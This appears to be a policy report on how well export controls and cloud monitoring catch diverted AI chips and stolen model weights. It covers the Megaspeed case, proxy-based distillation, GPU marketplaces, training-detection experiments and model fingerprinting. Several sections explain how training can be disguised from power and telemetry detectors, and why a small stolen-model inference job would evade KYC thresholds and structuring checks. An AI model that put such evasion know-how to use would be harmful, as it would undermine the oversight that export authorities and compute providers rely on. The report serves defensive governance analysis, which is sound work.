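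Some of Megaspeed's orders also closely match Apex's contracts. In one contract, Apex added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, exactly 249 times the usual 180 petaflops for a 72-chip Blackwell rack working on 16-bit numbers. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules from Aivres in July 2025. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers. The matches suggest that Megaspeed bought these machines to order for Apex, though Reuters does not make that connection. If Megaspeed did, BIS would have a good argument that the chips were "for" a Chinese company under the 2023 rule, even if they never left Malaysia.

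The same facts could have an innocent explanation, since customers often prepay for capacity that does not exist yet, and one that has prepaid billions will want security over the equipment. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used the computing power or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which retells the main Reuters story, adds that the documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

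### The case against Megaspeed and its denials

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which has produced no public charges against the company. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six people besides Huang. Its police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases.

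The order for the 249 GB300 modules went to Aivres a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Aivres may never have filled it, and Nvidia may have told its server makers about the list. But a chip maker that refuses a customer also has to make sure that its own buyers refuse that customer.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex to the Entity List, and it will presume against any licence application. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, notes that BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that any occurred. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. It adds that the government has not made its specific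 findings clear.

The smuggling allegation rests mainly on press investigations. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* repeats this and includes Nvidia's denial that Megaspeed has ties to China. Bloomberg counted imports of at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Crypto News Navigator, a weak source that reposted a summary, puts the imports at 136,000 chips and says Megaspeed imported more than it had visibly installed. The missing chips could have been smuggled, but they could also have been in warehouses or in data centers that nobody had looked into.

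Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its chips. The count would help establish whether the chips are where they should be, but it would not show who had been using them.

Several newspapers have also reported that officials suspected Huang of spying for Beijing, which China denies. Reuters could not verify this, although two of its sources said the evidence so far suggested that Huang had shared information but was not a trained spy. If the suspicion is correct, a person with links to Chinese intelligence was running a company with thousands of advanced chips. That is about as close as the public record comes to a case of a state using rented computing power, though even then nothing connects Megaspeed to stolen weights.

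### Resale in AI services

Companies that sell access to finished models have a similar problem. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies found that these companies reach American models through a grey market of "transfer stations". These proxy services pass a customer's requests on to the developer, so the developer sees the proxy and not the customer's country.

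Many requests also go through pools of premium accounts so that no single account hits its limit. The agencies name six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and assess that Beijing likely knew. That assessment concerns distillation, which requires only an account.

The agencies list signs that an account may belong to such an operation:

- use that continues around the clock, without the idle periods of a human user
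- an unusual ratio of subscription use to API use (requests that a program sends)
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once
- accounts that behave in a coordinated way
- sudden changes in identifying details

They recommend stronger identity checks and closer watching of single subscriptions with the traffic of a whole company.

Most of these signs would not help a company that rents out servers. Customers rent AI chips by the month to keep them busy, so constant use from the first day is normal for an honest tenant. The last two signs are more useful here. Three small tenants that open accounts in the same week, pay from the same bank and connect from the same network may be one customer.

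A provider can spot that only if all three rent from it. The agencies suggest that model developers, cloud providers and API platforms share indicators such as internet addresses, domains and timing patterns. Sharing would help with small rentals at unrelated data centers, which the November rule does not add together. However, neoclouds compete with one another and may not want to exchange customer data, and the advisory does not require them to.

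### Checking the customer's customers

The November rule's ownership check would probably have identified the parent of a customer like Apex, whose Singapore filings name Alibaba as the ultimate parent. National Law Review quotes BIS as saying that the check is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed was reportedly formed through a restructuring or spinoff of this kind.

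The rule requires a data center to check who owns its customers. This duty is weaker when the customer is a reseller, because a reseller with local owners passes the check whoever its own users are. The licence requirement still applies to computing power that reaches a Chinese company indirectly, but a data center can count that computing power only if it knows about the indirect user.

Customer checks also depend on the honesty of the company selling the chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two others with conspiring to send servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. According to Hindustan Times, prosecutors say that company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and diverted a substantial part of them. No court has convicted the defendants. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) quotes the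 prosecutors' description of a "rotating cast" of brokers. If the charges are true, the co-founder was helping buyers that Supermicro was supposed to check.

BIS also treats a data center's silence about its customers as a red flag, which removes the old advantage of not asking. This should work well against operators that are merely careless, but it will also catch some honest ones whose contracts forbid them to name their customers. It is less likely to catch front companies, which have every reason to answer promptly and completely.

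### What banks have learned about hidden owners

Banks have been looking for the owners behind corporate customers for much longer than cloud companies have, so their record is a reasonable guide to what such checks achieve. Since 2018 American banks have had to ask most corporate customers to name anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and one person who controls it. A bank can generally rely on the customer's answers unless it has reason to doubt them, so the check is weakest against customers who lie.

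The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that only about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying companies' true owners, and that about one in ten applied them effectively.

The best experiment on the subject tested firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially and sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. Telling firms about the international rules made them no more likely to follow them. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

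The experiment is old, some countries have tightened their laws since, and it tested company-formation firms rather than data centers. It is still relevant to cloud providers because the first document they will see is a certificate of incorporation, which proves that a company exists. If nobody checked the owner when the company was formed, the provider can't learn who the owner is by reading the certificate carefully.

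Even banks, which can see their customers' payments, do not always know who those customers really are. Between 2007 and 2015, Danske Bank's small Estonian branch handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, many of them companies with hidden owners. Cloud providers see far less of their customers' business, but a neocloud may have a few hundred tenants where a bank has millions, so it could examine each one more closely.

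### A small tenant behind a shell company

Megaspeed was visible because it was so big. It needed deposits in the billions and a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of data-center capacity, with a $300 million bank guarantee. The pledge to Apex went into a public register, and customs records listed the imports. These gave reporters and investigators something to find, but it still took about two years from the start of the American investigation for Megaspeed to be added to the Entity List.

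The intelligence unit of fifty analysts, with its six rented servers, would leave almost none of this behind. Investigators who needed two years would reach it long after its work was done. If the unit lost its account, it could start again with another company, whereas Megaspeed could not easily replace its data centers under another name.

Small customers also take more work to check relative to what they are worth. Suppose a provider has 2,000 small corporate customers, one of which is a front, and its ownership check catches 80 percent of fronts but wrongly flags 3 percent of honest customers. The provider would flag about 60 honest companies to have an 80 percent chance of catching the front. At two days each, investigating them would take one employee about six months. A provider would gladly do that much work for a tenant worth $7 billion, but it is hard to justify for customers worth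 a few thousand dollars a month.

Even if a check showed that the tenant belonged to a Shenzhen company, the rule might let the provider keep it as a customer, because six servers are far below the November threshold.

Providers could ask small customers for evidence that is hard to fake, such as several years of accounts, named staff or an office that somebody can visit. But many real AI start-ups could not supply it. They are new, have few employees and no revenue, work from a shared office and want to rent as many chips as their investors will pay for.

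## Peer-to-peer GPU marketplaces

A customer who wants one server for a month can rent it on a peer-to-peer marketplace instead of from a cloud company. The machines' owners, called hosts, range from data centers with unsold capacity to people with a gaming PC. The evidence on these markets consists of the platforms' terms, their claims about size, and published speed measurements.

### Brokers and token networks

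Vast.ai, one of the best-known marketplaces, is a broker. A host installs the operating system and Nvidia's drivers, opens the machine to the network, and lists it with a price and an end date for the offer. A renter picks a machine from the list, and Vast.ai's software starts the renter's program on it. If the machine breaks, the host has to fix it without help from Vast.ai.

A broker can always close an account or answer a subpoena. Under TensorDock's *Terms of Service*, a renter makes its offer to TensorDock, another broker, and the hosts have separate terms. A reply in the fast.ai forum thread *Vast.ai*, apparently from the company, describes Vast.ai as a Delaware corporation whose card payments go through Stripe. Those payments can be traced to the cardholder's bank.

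Akash and io.net are token-based networks, which pay hosts partly or wholly in their own cryptocurrencies. On Akash, the renter posts the hardware it needs and the most it will pay, hosts bid, and the renter chooses among the bids. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, records the lease and holds the payment. No company has to approve the match. Anyone, including investigators, can see which account leased how many GPUs from which host, which an ordinary cloud doesn't make public, but the ledger doesn't show who is behind the account.

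Identity checks differ widely between marketplaces. Akash's ledger identifies renters only by their accounts, so any check on names has to come from the host or from a company that runs a website for the network. TensorDock requires anyone renting for a company to promise that they are authorised to act for it. MicroDC, a small platform, requires both hosts and renters to upload government ID and pass a liveness check, which confirms that a real person is in front of the camera. It also bars accounts from countries under US sanctions or on EU or UN embargo lists. It is unclear whether this rule covers China, since the EU has an arms embargo on it but the United States does not sanction the country as a whole. Government ID also identifies only the person who opened the account, who may be working for somebody else.

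### How many GPUs are on offer

Most figures for the size of these markets are the platforms' own claims. In 2025 Vast.ai advertised more than 10,000 GPUs, including both gaming cards and data-center chips such as the H100. Salad, which pays gamers to lend their PCs, has advertised about 60,000 GPUs active each day, nearly all of them gaming cards. Akash's public dashboard is closer to a measurement because it collects reports from the hosts' software. In 2025 it showed hundreds of GPUs.

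Token networks have particular trouble counting their GPUs. Some reward hosts for being available even when nobody rents their machines, so a host can profit by registering a GPU that doesn't exist. In April 2024 io.net, which was then advertising hundreds of thousands of GPUs, reported that close to 1.8 million fake ones had tried to connect. It added tests that check each machine's computing power by having it do a calculation.

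The type of GPU matters more than the total number. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 GB of memory, and even the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes up about 610 GB. One copy would need about 30 of these cards, including some memory for the conversation. Few gaming PCs have more than one or two, so most machines on Salad could run a model that size only by working together over the internet.

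### Running one model across the internet

*Petals: Collaborative Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Models* (Borzunov et al., 2022) describes the best-known test of splitting a language model across several machines. Language models process text in a series of layers. In Petals, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, runs them and passes the result to the next machine. The calculation for each new token has to pass through all the machines before the next token can start.

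The team ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on three servers with one Nvidia A100 each, and then divided those servers into 12 smaller virtual ones. They varied the connection speed and the round-trip delay (the time a message takes to reach another machine and return). They also ran it on 14 real machines across Europe and North America. The speeds below are for one conversation with a short text.

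| Machines | Connection | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 servers | 1 gigabit/s | Under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| 3 servers | 100 megabit/s | Under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| 3 servers | 100 megabit/s | 100 ms | 1.23 |
| 12 virtual servers | 100 megabit/s | Under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| 12 virtual servers | 100 megabit/s | 100 ms | 0.57 |
| 14 real machines | Mixed | Mixed | 0.83 |

Cutting the connection speed by a factor of ten barely slowed generation, because very little data moves for each token. BLOOM's layers pass on 14,336 numbers per token, which Petals compresses to about 14 KB and can send in about a millisecond at 100 megabits a second. Raising the network delay to 100 ms had a much larger effect, adding 70 to 80 ms per machine for every token, whether there were three machines or twelve.

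If the same delay applied to 30 gaming cards running Mistral Large 4, network delay alone would add more than two seconds per token, and an agent would need about two and a half days to write 100,000 tokens. The same job would take just under an hour on the rented B200 servers described earlier. With hosts closer together and a 20 ms delay, it might take half a day. Faster chips would not help much, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least 55 ms.

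Petals has become faster, and the project has since reported up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, and up to 4 for Falcon, with 180 billion. Delay matters less for bulk work. When the team sent 64 texts at once through the 14 scattered machines, for a task that only reads text and writes nothing, the machines processed about 180 tokens a second in total. An agency could use such a network to sort intercepted messages overnight, but it would be too slow for AI agents working through long hacking tasks.

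Scattered machines also fail. *Section C · Economics & operations*, one person's unofficial guide to Vast.ai, puts the typical small operator at 95 to 99 percent reliability and hobbyists lower. If 30 machines each work 97 percent of the time and fail independently, all 30 are up together only about 40 percent of the time. Petals can switch to a replacement machine mid-conversation, but only if a spare machine already has the right layers loaded.

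Renting one whole server avoids all this, and separate servers can each run their own copy of the model. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on contributed machines, had each contributor's machine generate text from a complete copy of a 32-billion-weight model.

Hosts with eight-GPU servers are mostly professionals. According to the unofficial guide, data-center hosts are the most reliable group on Vast.ai, and prices for the same GPU vary about threefold between the cheapest and the best listings. A state that rented six eight-GPU servers would in effect be renting from small cloud companies through a broker.

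### Why a thief would distrust the host

A host owns the machine and controls its operating system. Vast.ai runs a renter's program in a container, which separates it from other programs but not from the host's administrator, who can usually read the files inside. The weights also have to be in the chips' memory to run the model. Some platforms forbid hosts to look at a renter's data or memory, but a renter running a stolen model cannot sue over a breach without admitting to the theft. Some hardware can hide data from the host, but hosts on these marketplaces seldom offer it.

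Most hosts would probably never look through a renter's files, and a terabyte of weights doesn't stand out when many renters load open models of that size. But hosts come and go, and each replacement might be one that looks. Suppose one host in a hundred searches its renters' files, and a unit with six servers has to replace each of them every month. Over a year it would use 72 hosts, with a roughly even chance that at least one had searched its files.

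If a state ran a stolen model this way, a host that recognised it could sell it, publish it or report it to the developer, and the state would lose its exclusive use and its secrecy. The host could also read the analysts' queries. Petals splits the weights among hosts so that none has them all, but Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever holds the first layers can reconstruct the text that users send in.

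Any organisation can become a host, including an intelligence agency. Until 2021, the FBI secretly ran Anom, a supplier of encrypted phones to criminals, and read its customers' messages. Listing a few well-priced eight-GPU servers would be much easier than running a phone supplier.

### Who needs a licence when hosts are scattered

The November 2026 rule works best when one company owns the chips and knows its customers. On a marketplace, the host has the chips but often doesn't know who is renting them, and the broker has the renter's account details.

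According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule applies to the data center's owner or operator "or other party making the transfer". That covers the host, who owns the machine, although someone in Poland renting out a gaming PC might not expect to count as a data center operator. Like any operator, the host would be liable only if they had "knowledge" of a covered customer. The broker is a better target for enforcement. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to anyone "in possession of, or responsible for" the hardware, and notes that data centers operated by American companies are not exempt. A broker that sets the terms, takes the payment and starts the renter's program has considerable responsibility for what the hardware does, but it could argue that it only connects hosts with renters.

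A 2009 opinion also favors brokers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes the opinion as covering grid computing as well as the cloud, and says that BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. Grid computing pools many separate computers, which is close to what these marketplaces do. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position without fully overturning it, so renting out computing power below the threshold is probably still not an export.

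A token network may have no broker at all. The US Treasury faced a similar problem with Tornado Cash, blockchain software that hid where cryptocurrency came from. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it, but a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to block software that nobody owns or can change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. A jury still convicted one of the developers in 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. BIS would probably also have more success against the people who run a network's websites than against the network itself.

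Whether a marketplace's hosts count together as "linked data centers" may depend on whether linked sites must both balance workloads and replicate data, or do only one of these. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster put "and" between the two conditions, while Katten puts "or". If both are required, most marketplaces are unlinked. Two hosts on Vast.ai, for example, share a search page and a payment system but do not copy each other's data. If either is enough, a network that spreads jobs across its hosts might qualify by balancing workloads alone.

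The closest matches to what Holland & Knight calls a "single pooled resource" are groups of hosts that run a single model, as in Petals, and the clusters that io.net assembles from GPUs in different places. But if the renter's own software links the machines, the hosts may not know they are linked. A very literal reading would make this problem worse by covering any two data centers, since the internet already allows them to work together.

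Six servers are far below the threshold, so this matters only if other covered customers are using the same sites. Many gaming cards don't count towards the threshold, because US rules exempt cards not meant for data centers if their total processing performance (TPP) is under 4,800. The RTX 3090 is exempt. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so it does count, but it would take about 2,270 of them to exceed the threshold.

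### Whether marketplaces should screen renters

The first argument against screening customers is that these marketplaces are small. Vast.ai's entire advertised stock is about a tenth of what Tencent reportedly leased from Oracle, and most GPUs on the consumer platforms are of little use for running a frontier model. Universal ID checks would mainly affect students and hobbyists renting one card for less than a dollar an hour, and would leave small companies holding thousands of passport scans that hackers would target. A state with a stolen model also has a strong reason to avoid these marketplaces, since the host might copy the weights.

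Market share is a poor guide to whether a marketplace could supply enough chips, because fifty analysts need only 48 B200s, or six servers. The larger platforms probably have six suitable servers for rent at any one time. A neocloud that has promised its chip supplier to refuse Chinese companies could also list its idle servers with a broker, and the promise would then be only as effective as the broker's checks. As neoclouds turn Chinese customers away, more of that demand may move to brokers.

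Brokers could limit the burden by checking only renters who want a lot of GPU memory in one machine. A rule that applied above 500 GB would cover every eight-GPU server with H100s or better and leave out nearly everyone renting gaming cards. Brokers could ask the renters it covers for a passport and the names of their company's owners, and data-center hosts could refuse to list with brokers that don't. It would be harder to get token networks to run these checks, but their professional hosts buy chips from suppliers who can ask where the computing power goes.

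## Experiments on telling training from inference

Customer checks fail against a convincing front company, so researchers have also studied what a provider can learn from the chips themselves. Nearly all of this work tries to detect training, because the researchers worry about companies or governments secretly building dangerous models. The experiments are fairly good evidence that an observer can tell training from inference, but a thief who already has the weights can run the model without training anything.

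### Why screening starts with size

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American cloud companies check the identity of any customer whose computing passes a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. A provider can apply this threshold without looking at anyone's data because it bills by the chip-hour, and chip-hours multiplied by the chip's speed give the most operations the customer could have carried out.

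Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold. Training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars, so most customers would be far below the threshold and a handful would be well above it. Providers would usually know about large customers early, because anyone who needs thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with a sales team. If a customer's use grew gradually, the provider could set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

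In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) examined what providers can see, partly by interviewing six of them. The order shows how many chips the customer wants and how they connect. Billing records show how long the customer keeps them, and routine monitoring shows power use and the traffic between servers. A frontier training run stands out on all of these measures because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, keeps them busy at a steady rate, and moves a lot of data between servers but little to or from the internet.

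They estimate that a run of 10^26 operations, the US reporting threshold at the time, takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of full speed. The chip count looks somewhat high, since about 38,000 would be enough at the H100 speed given earlier. Either figure is roughly a thousand times the 48 B200s that the intelligence unit of fifty analysts would rent. At full speed, those 48 chips would need 29 years to perform 10^26 operations.

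Egan and Heim explicitly exclude inference from their proposal. They also thought a small number of controlled chips was unlikely to worry the United States, because it would give China no advantage over the AI it already had. That assumption was sensible for customers running their own models, but it fails for a customer with a stolen frontier model, because the weights provide the advantage and six servers are enough to run them.

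According to Heim and colleagues, providers could probably recognise very large inference jobs. A state that offered a stolen model to its whole population would therefore show up as a large customer, but it would look like any company with a popular chatbot. The small unit would hardly show up. Its 200 agents, each writing 30 tokens a second, would produce about 24 kilobytes of text a second, roughly the traffic of one person streaming music.

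### Three detectors

Training leaves a physical trace because it takes more computation per token than inference. In inference, the chips run text through the model in one direction, called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the corrections used to update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token. When many chips train together, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in step.

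In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia's management software already provides, including power draw, temperature and memory in use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (some with models as large as DeepSeek-V3) and 185 were other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label short samples as training or not. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs over five rounds, training the detector on each round's disguises before inventing new ones.

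A customer or operator with enough control over a machine could falsify readings from its software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They took ten million measurements a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 kinds of other work. They tested their detector on models it was not trained on, and also made 680 recordings of disguised training.

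Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied in simulation whether one power meter could be used to detect training across a whole data center. They had no measurements from a real site, so they generated power traces from a published model of how training behaves and their own model of inference. Their program searches for the rhythm of training, about one cycle a second, and follows it as it drifts, using a method also used in sonar and gravitational-wave research.

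| Study | What it measures | Ordinary jobs | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine software readings, once a second | 98.2% of samples labelled correctly | 43–87% of training caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables | 97% of recordings labelled correctly | 48–88% of training caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day |

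The low figures in the last column come from harsh tests. Rahman and Tajdari got theirs by letting the evader study the inner workings of the previous detector. Their detector was right 92 percent of the time on average across disguises it had not been trained on, or 95 percent with those attacks excluded. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2 percent for this, but that is the figure for the whole collection.) Once trained on examples of a disguise, the detector identified it every time. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their own worst result to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that looks for when the chip updates the weights.

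Disguising training also makes it less efficient. On the H200, the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In the simulation, the disguise that worked best did not slow training but made the model learn less from each token. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a small test of it on real hardware, training needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Their model had only 30 million weights, so the test is only a rough guide to how much extra computing a frontier developer would need.

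All three have limits as tools for a cloud company. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the customer doesn't control the server's operating system, which is true of a virtual machine but often not of a whole rented server. Gargiulo and Kulp's method requires someone to attach a probe to the hardware, and their largest model has 21 billion weights, small enough to fit on one chip. In the simulation, the main job draws 90 percent of the power used by the site's AI work. A tenant with six servers in a large data center would draw too little power to stand out, whatever it was doing.

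### A correct answer that clears the thief

All of these studies treat inference as the harmless result. Kimpson and colleagues ask whether a site that has declared inference is really training. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for cloud companies, in which customers would state what they are going to run and the provider would check this against signals from the chips, following up where the two disagree or the signals are unclear. A thief who truthfully declared inference would pass, and a better detector would confirm the declaration more reliably.

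A thief running a stolen model for inference would not have to pay to disguise the job. The best argument that these detectors favour the defender is that disguising a job is expensive, but this applies only to people who need to hide what type of job they are running.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reject the idea that training uses more precise number formats than inference, because some developers also train with low-precision numbers. They are more hopeful about checking whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, a method they think engineers could get working in less than three years. This check would not flag a stolen model being run for inference, because its weights stay fixed.

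A training detector might still help in a few situations. A state may want to adapt the stolen model, for example by training it a little further so that it stops refusing certain requests. Rahman and Tajdari's detector detects this kind of work, but many honest customers adapt models too, and the job can take only hours. A false alarm might also lead somebody to look more closely. Kimpson and colleagues warn that inference in large batches can have a regular rhythm like that of training, and an agency sorting intercepted messages overnight might run the model this way. But the meter would not pick up that rhythm from a small tenant.

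Classifiers could be more useful for the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems, because the chips' power and memory readings could in principle help show whether a customer was really recommending videos. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, though. The inference jobs that Rahman and Tajdari list are language models, image classifiers, speech recognition and image generation, not recommender systems.

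### Recognising a particular model

To find a stolen model, a provider would need to identify the model a customer was running. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this was largely impossible without looking at the customer's code or data. Four kinds of evidence might narrow down which model is running, and they differ mainly in what an observer must be able to see.

Some classifiers do more than separate training from inference. Heim and colleagues cite one, built from records of AI jobs on an MIT supercomputer, that distinguished ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a 2026 system that tells families of inference jobs apart with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE reads detailed counters inside the chip, and collecting them makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, so a provider could use it for a brief spot check but not continuously. Even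 with perfect accuracy, WAVE would identify only the family, and a stolen frontier model could well belong to the same family as the open models that thousands of customers run lawfully.

Gargiulo and Kulp cite several studies in which researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from outside the chip. In one, Maia and colleagues (2022) measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. The researchers mostly think of this as an attack on a model's owner, but a provider could use the same signals to check its own machines. A closed frontier model probably has a combination of layers, layer sizes and experts that no open model shares, so its design might identify it.

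The developer would first have to tell cloud companies the model's design, which developers guard closely. The provider would also need a sensor near each machine it wanted to check. Recognising a trillion weights spread over eight chips is much harder than recognising a small network on one. Honest customers would also have good reason to object. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that reconstructs users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model routes its tokens, so a sensor good enough to identify the model might reveal what people were asking it.

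If a developer gave providers a digital fingerprint of its model's weights file, they could search their disks for an exact match. This would find a careless thief, but the match fails once anyone converts the file to another format, which people routinely do when they compress a model. Comparing the statistics of the weights tolerates more changes. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used such a comparison to claim that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and other researchers disputed the method, so a match of this kind would be a reason to investigate but not proof.

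Both comparisons require access to the customer's files. Heim and colleagues note that providers open these only for maintenance or when the law compels them to, and a customer can stop the provider from reading them at all by encrypting the data. Providers do see how much data comes in and where it comes from. People usually download open models from public sites such as Hugging Face, so a terabyte from a private address is a little unusual. But many companies upload their own private models, so this is a weak clue.

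The owner of a stolen model may be able to recognise a copy from its answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified 42 versions of language models with more than 95 percent accuracy, using as few as eight questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests more strictly whether a service's answers have the same statistical pattern as those of a reference model. Of 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models, 11 did not match. This stricter test is less suited to finding stolen models, because compression changes the pattern and a compressed copy could fail to match its original.

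A developer can also plant an identifying mark in a model in advance. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, and the models largely kept giving it after further training. Watermarks added to text as each word is chosen are less useful, because they often come from the software that runs the model, which someone who copied only the weights would not have.

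A model can sometimes be identified by an accidental mark. In June 2024, a team from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest recognised its own model in one released by a group that included Stanford students. Both models could read the characters on a set of ancient bamboo slips, and they made the same mistakes. The Tsinghua team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and had not published the data. The students apologised and withdrew their model. The Tsinghua model was already public, so this was plagiarism rather than theft, but the same kind of evidence could expose a stolen closed model.

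These tests all require putting questions to the suspect model, or at least reading much of what it writes. If a front company sells the stolen model as a chatbot, the developer can do this by opening an account. If fifty analysts use the model behind a private login, the developer never sees its answers. Investigators might later recover some output, such as code left behind after a hacking operation, but a few edited fragments are a poor basis for identifying one model among hundreds.

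Providers could require customers to let them send test questions to the model. They would then need some kind of proof from the chip that the model answering the questions was also doing the rest of the work.

### Jobs split across several providers

AI developers could avoid reporting rules by dividing a training run among several accounts or cloud companies, much as bank customers sometimes break a large payment into small ones, which is called structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch this by pooling their reports. They base this on reasoning about what training requires and have not tested it.

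Their method has two steps. First, each provider compares a job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as "potentially training". Second, providers report the large jobs, under an identifier for each customer, to one another or to a regulator. The regulator then adds up the jobs that belong together:

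- It adds jobs that run one after another, because a developer can stop training, move the half-finished weights and carry on elsewhere.
- It adds jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange a lot of data, because the parallel parts of a training run have to share their updates.

This is a good way to look for training, because a developer can add pointless activity to disguise a run but can't remove the operations that training needs, and has to finish before the model is out of date. Seferis and Fist would cap operations per second so low that a frontier run under the cap would take at least three to four years. For a run of 10^26 operations, that cap is equivalent to 350 to 470 B200s running at full speed, close to the 334 needed to exceed the November threshold.

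Inference copies get past both steps. Suppose the fifty analysts rent each of their six servers from a different company. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for the first step, which one eight-GPU server would need 21 months at full speed to reach. The six copies exchange no data, so the second step would not add them together. Even if the regulator did add them, the total would be 48 chips, far below the limit, whereas a training run split up to hide its size adds up to something large.

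If the analysts counted all six servers at one provider as a single job, the job would cross 10^24 operations after about three and a half months and be labelled "potentially training". The label would be wrong, but it could lead to an inspection, so this crude rule might be more useful than an accurate classifier when a small customer is running inference.

Pooling reports also gets harder as jobs get smaller. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run, which is few enough that they could reasonably share reports. Far more companies can supply a single eight-GPU server, and so can professional hosts on peer-to-peer marketplaces. Knowing where the users are does little to narrow the search. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates inference as easier to move than training but says it should stay close to its users to respond quickly. Speed matters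 for a commercial chatbot, but an analyst can tolerate an extra fifth of a second from a server on another continent.

Seferis and Fist think their method could fail for training if developers learned to train in pieces that hardly communicate. The experiments they cite cut communication by a factor of 500, but used only four servers and small models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan are more worried. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), they expect such techniques to make training runs easier to split and harder to detect or shut down. Inference can already be split this way, since separate copies of a model hardly communicate with each other.

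Random inspection has a similar weakness. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of their work and that inspectors check a sample of the chips. He proved that a developer can't lower its odds of being caught by spreading a forbidden training run over more chips for less time each, because the number of snapshots depends on the total chip time. For the same reason, a small job is hard to find however it is arranged. The analysts' 48 chips would use about 17,500 chip-days in a year, while a run of 10^26 operations on H100s takes about 3.4 million.

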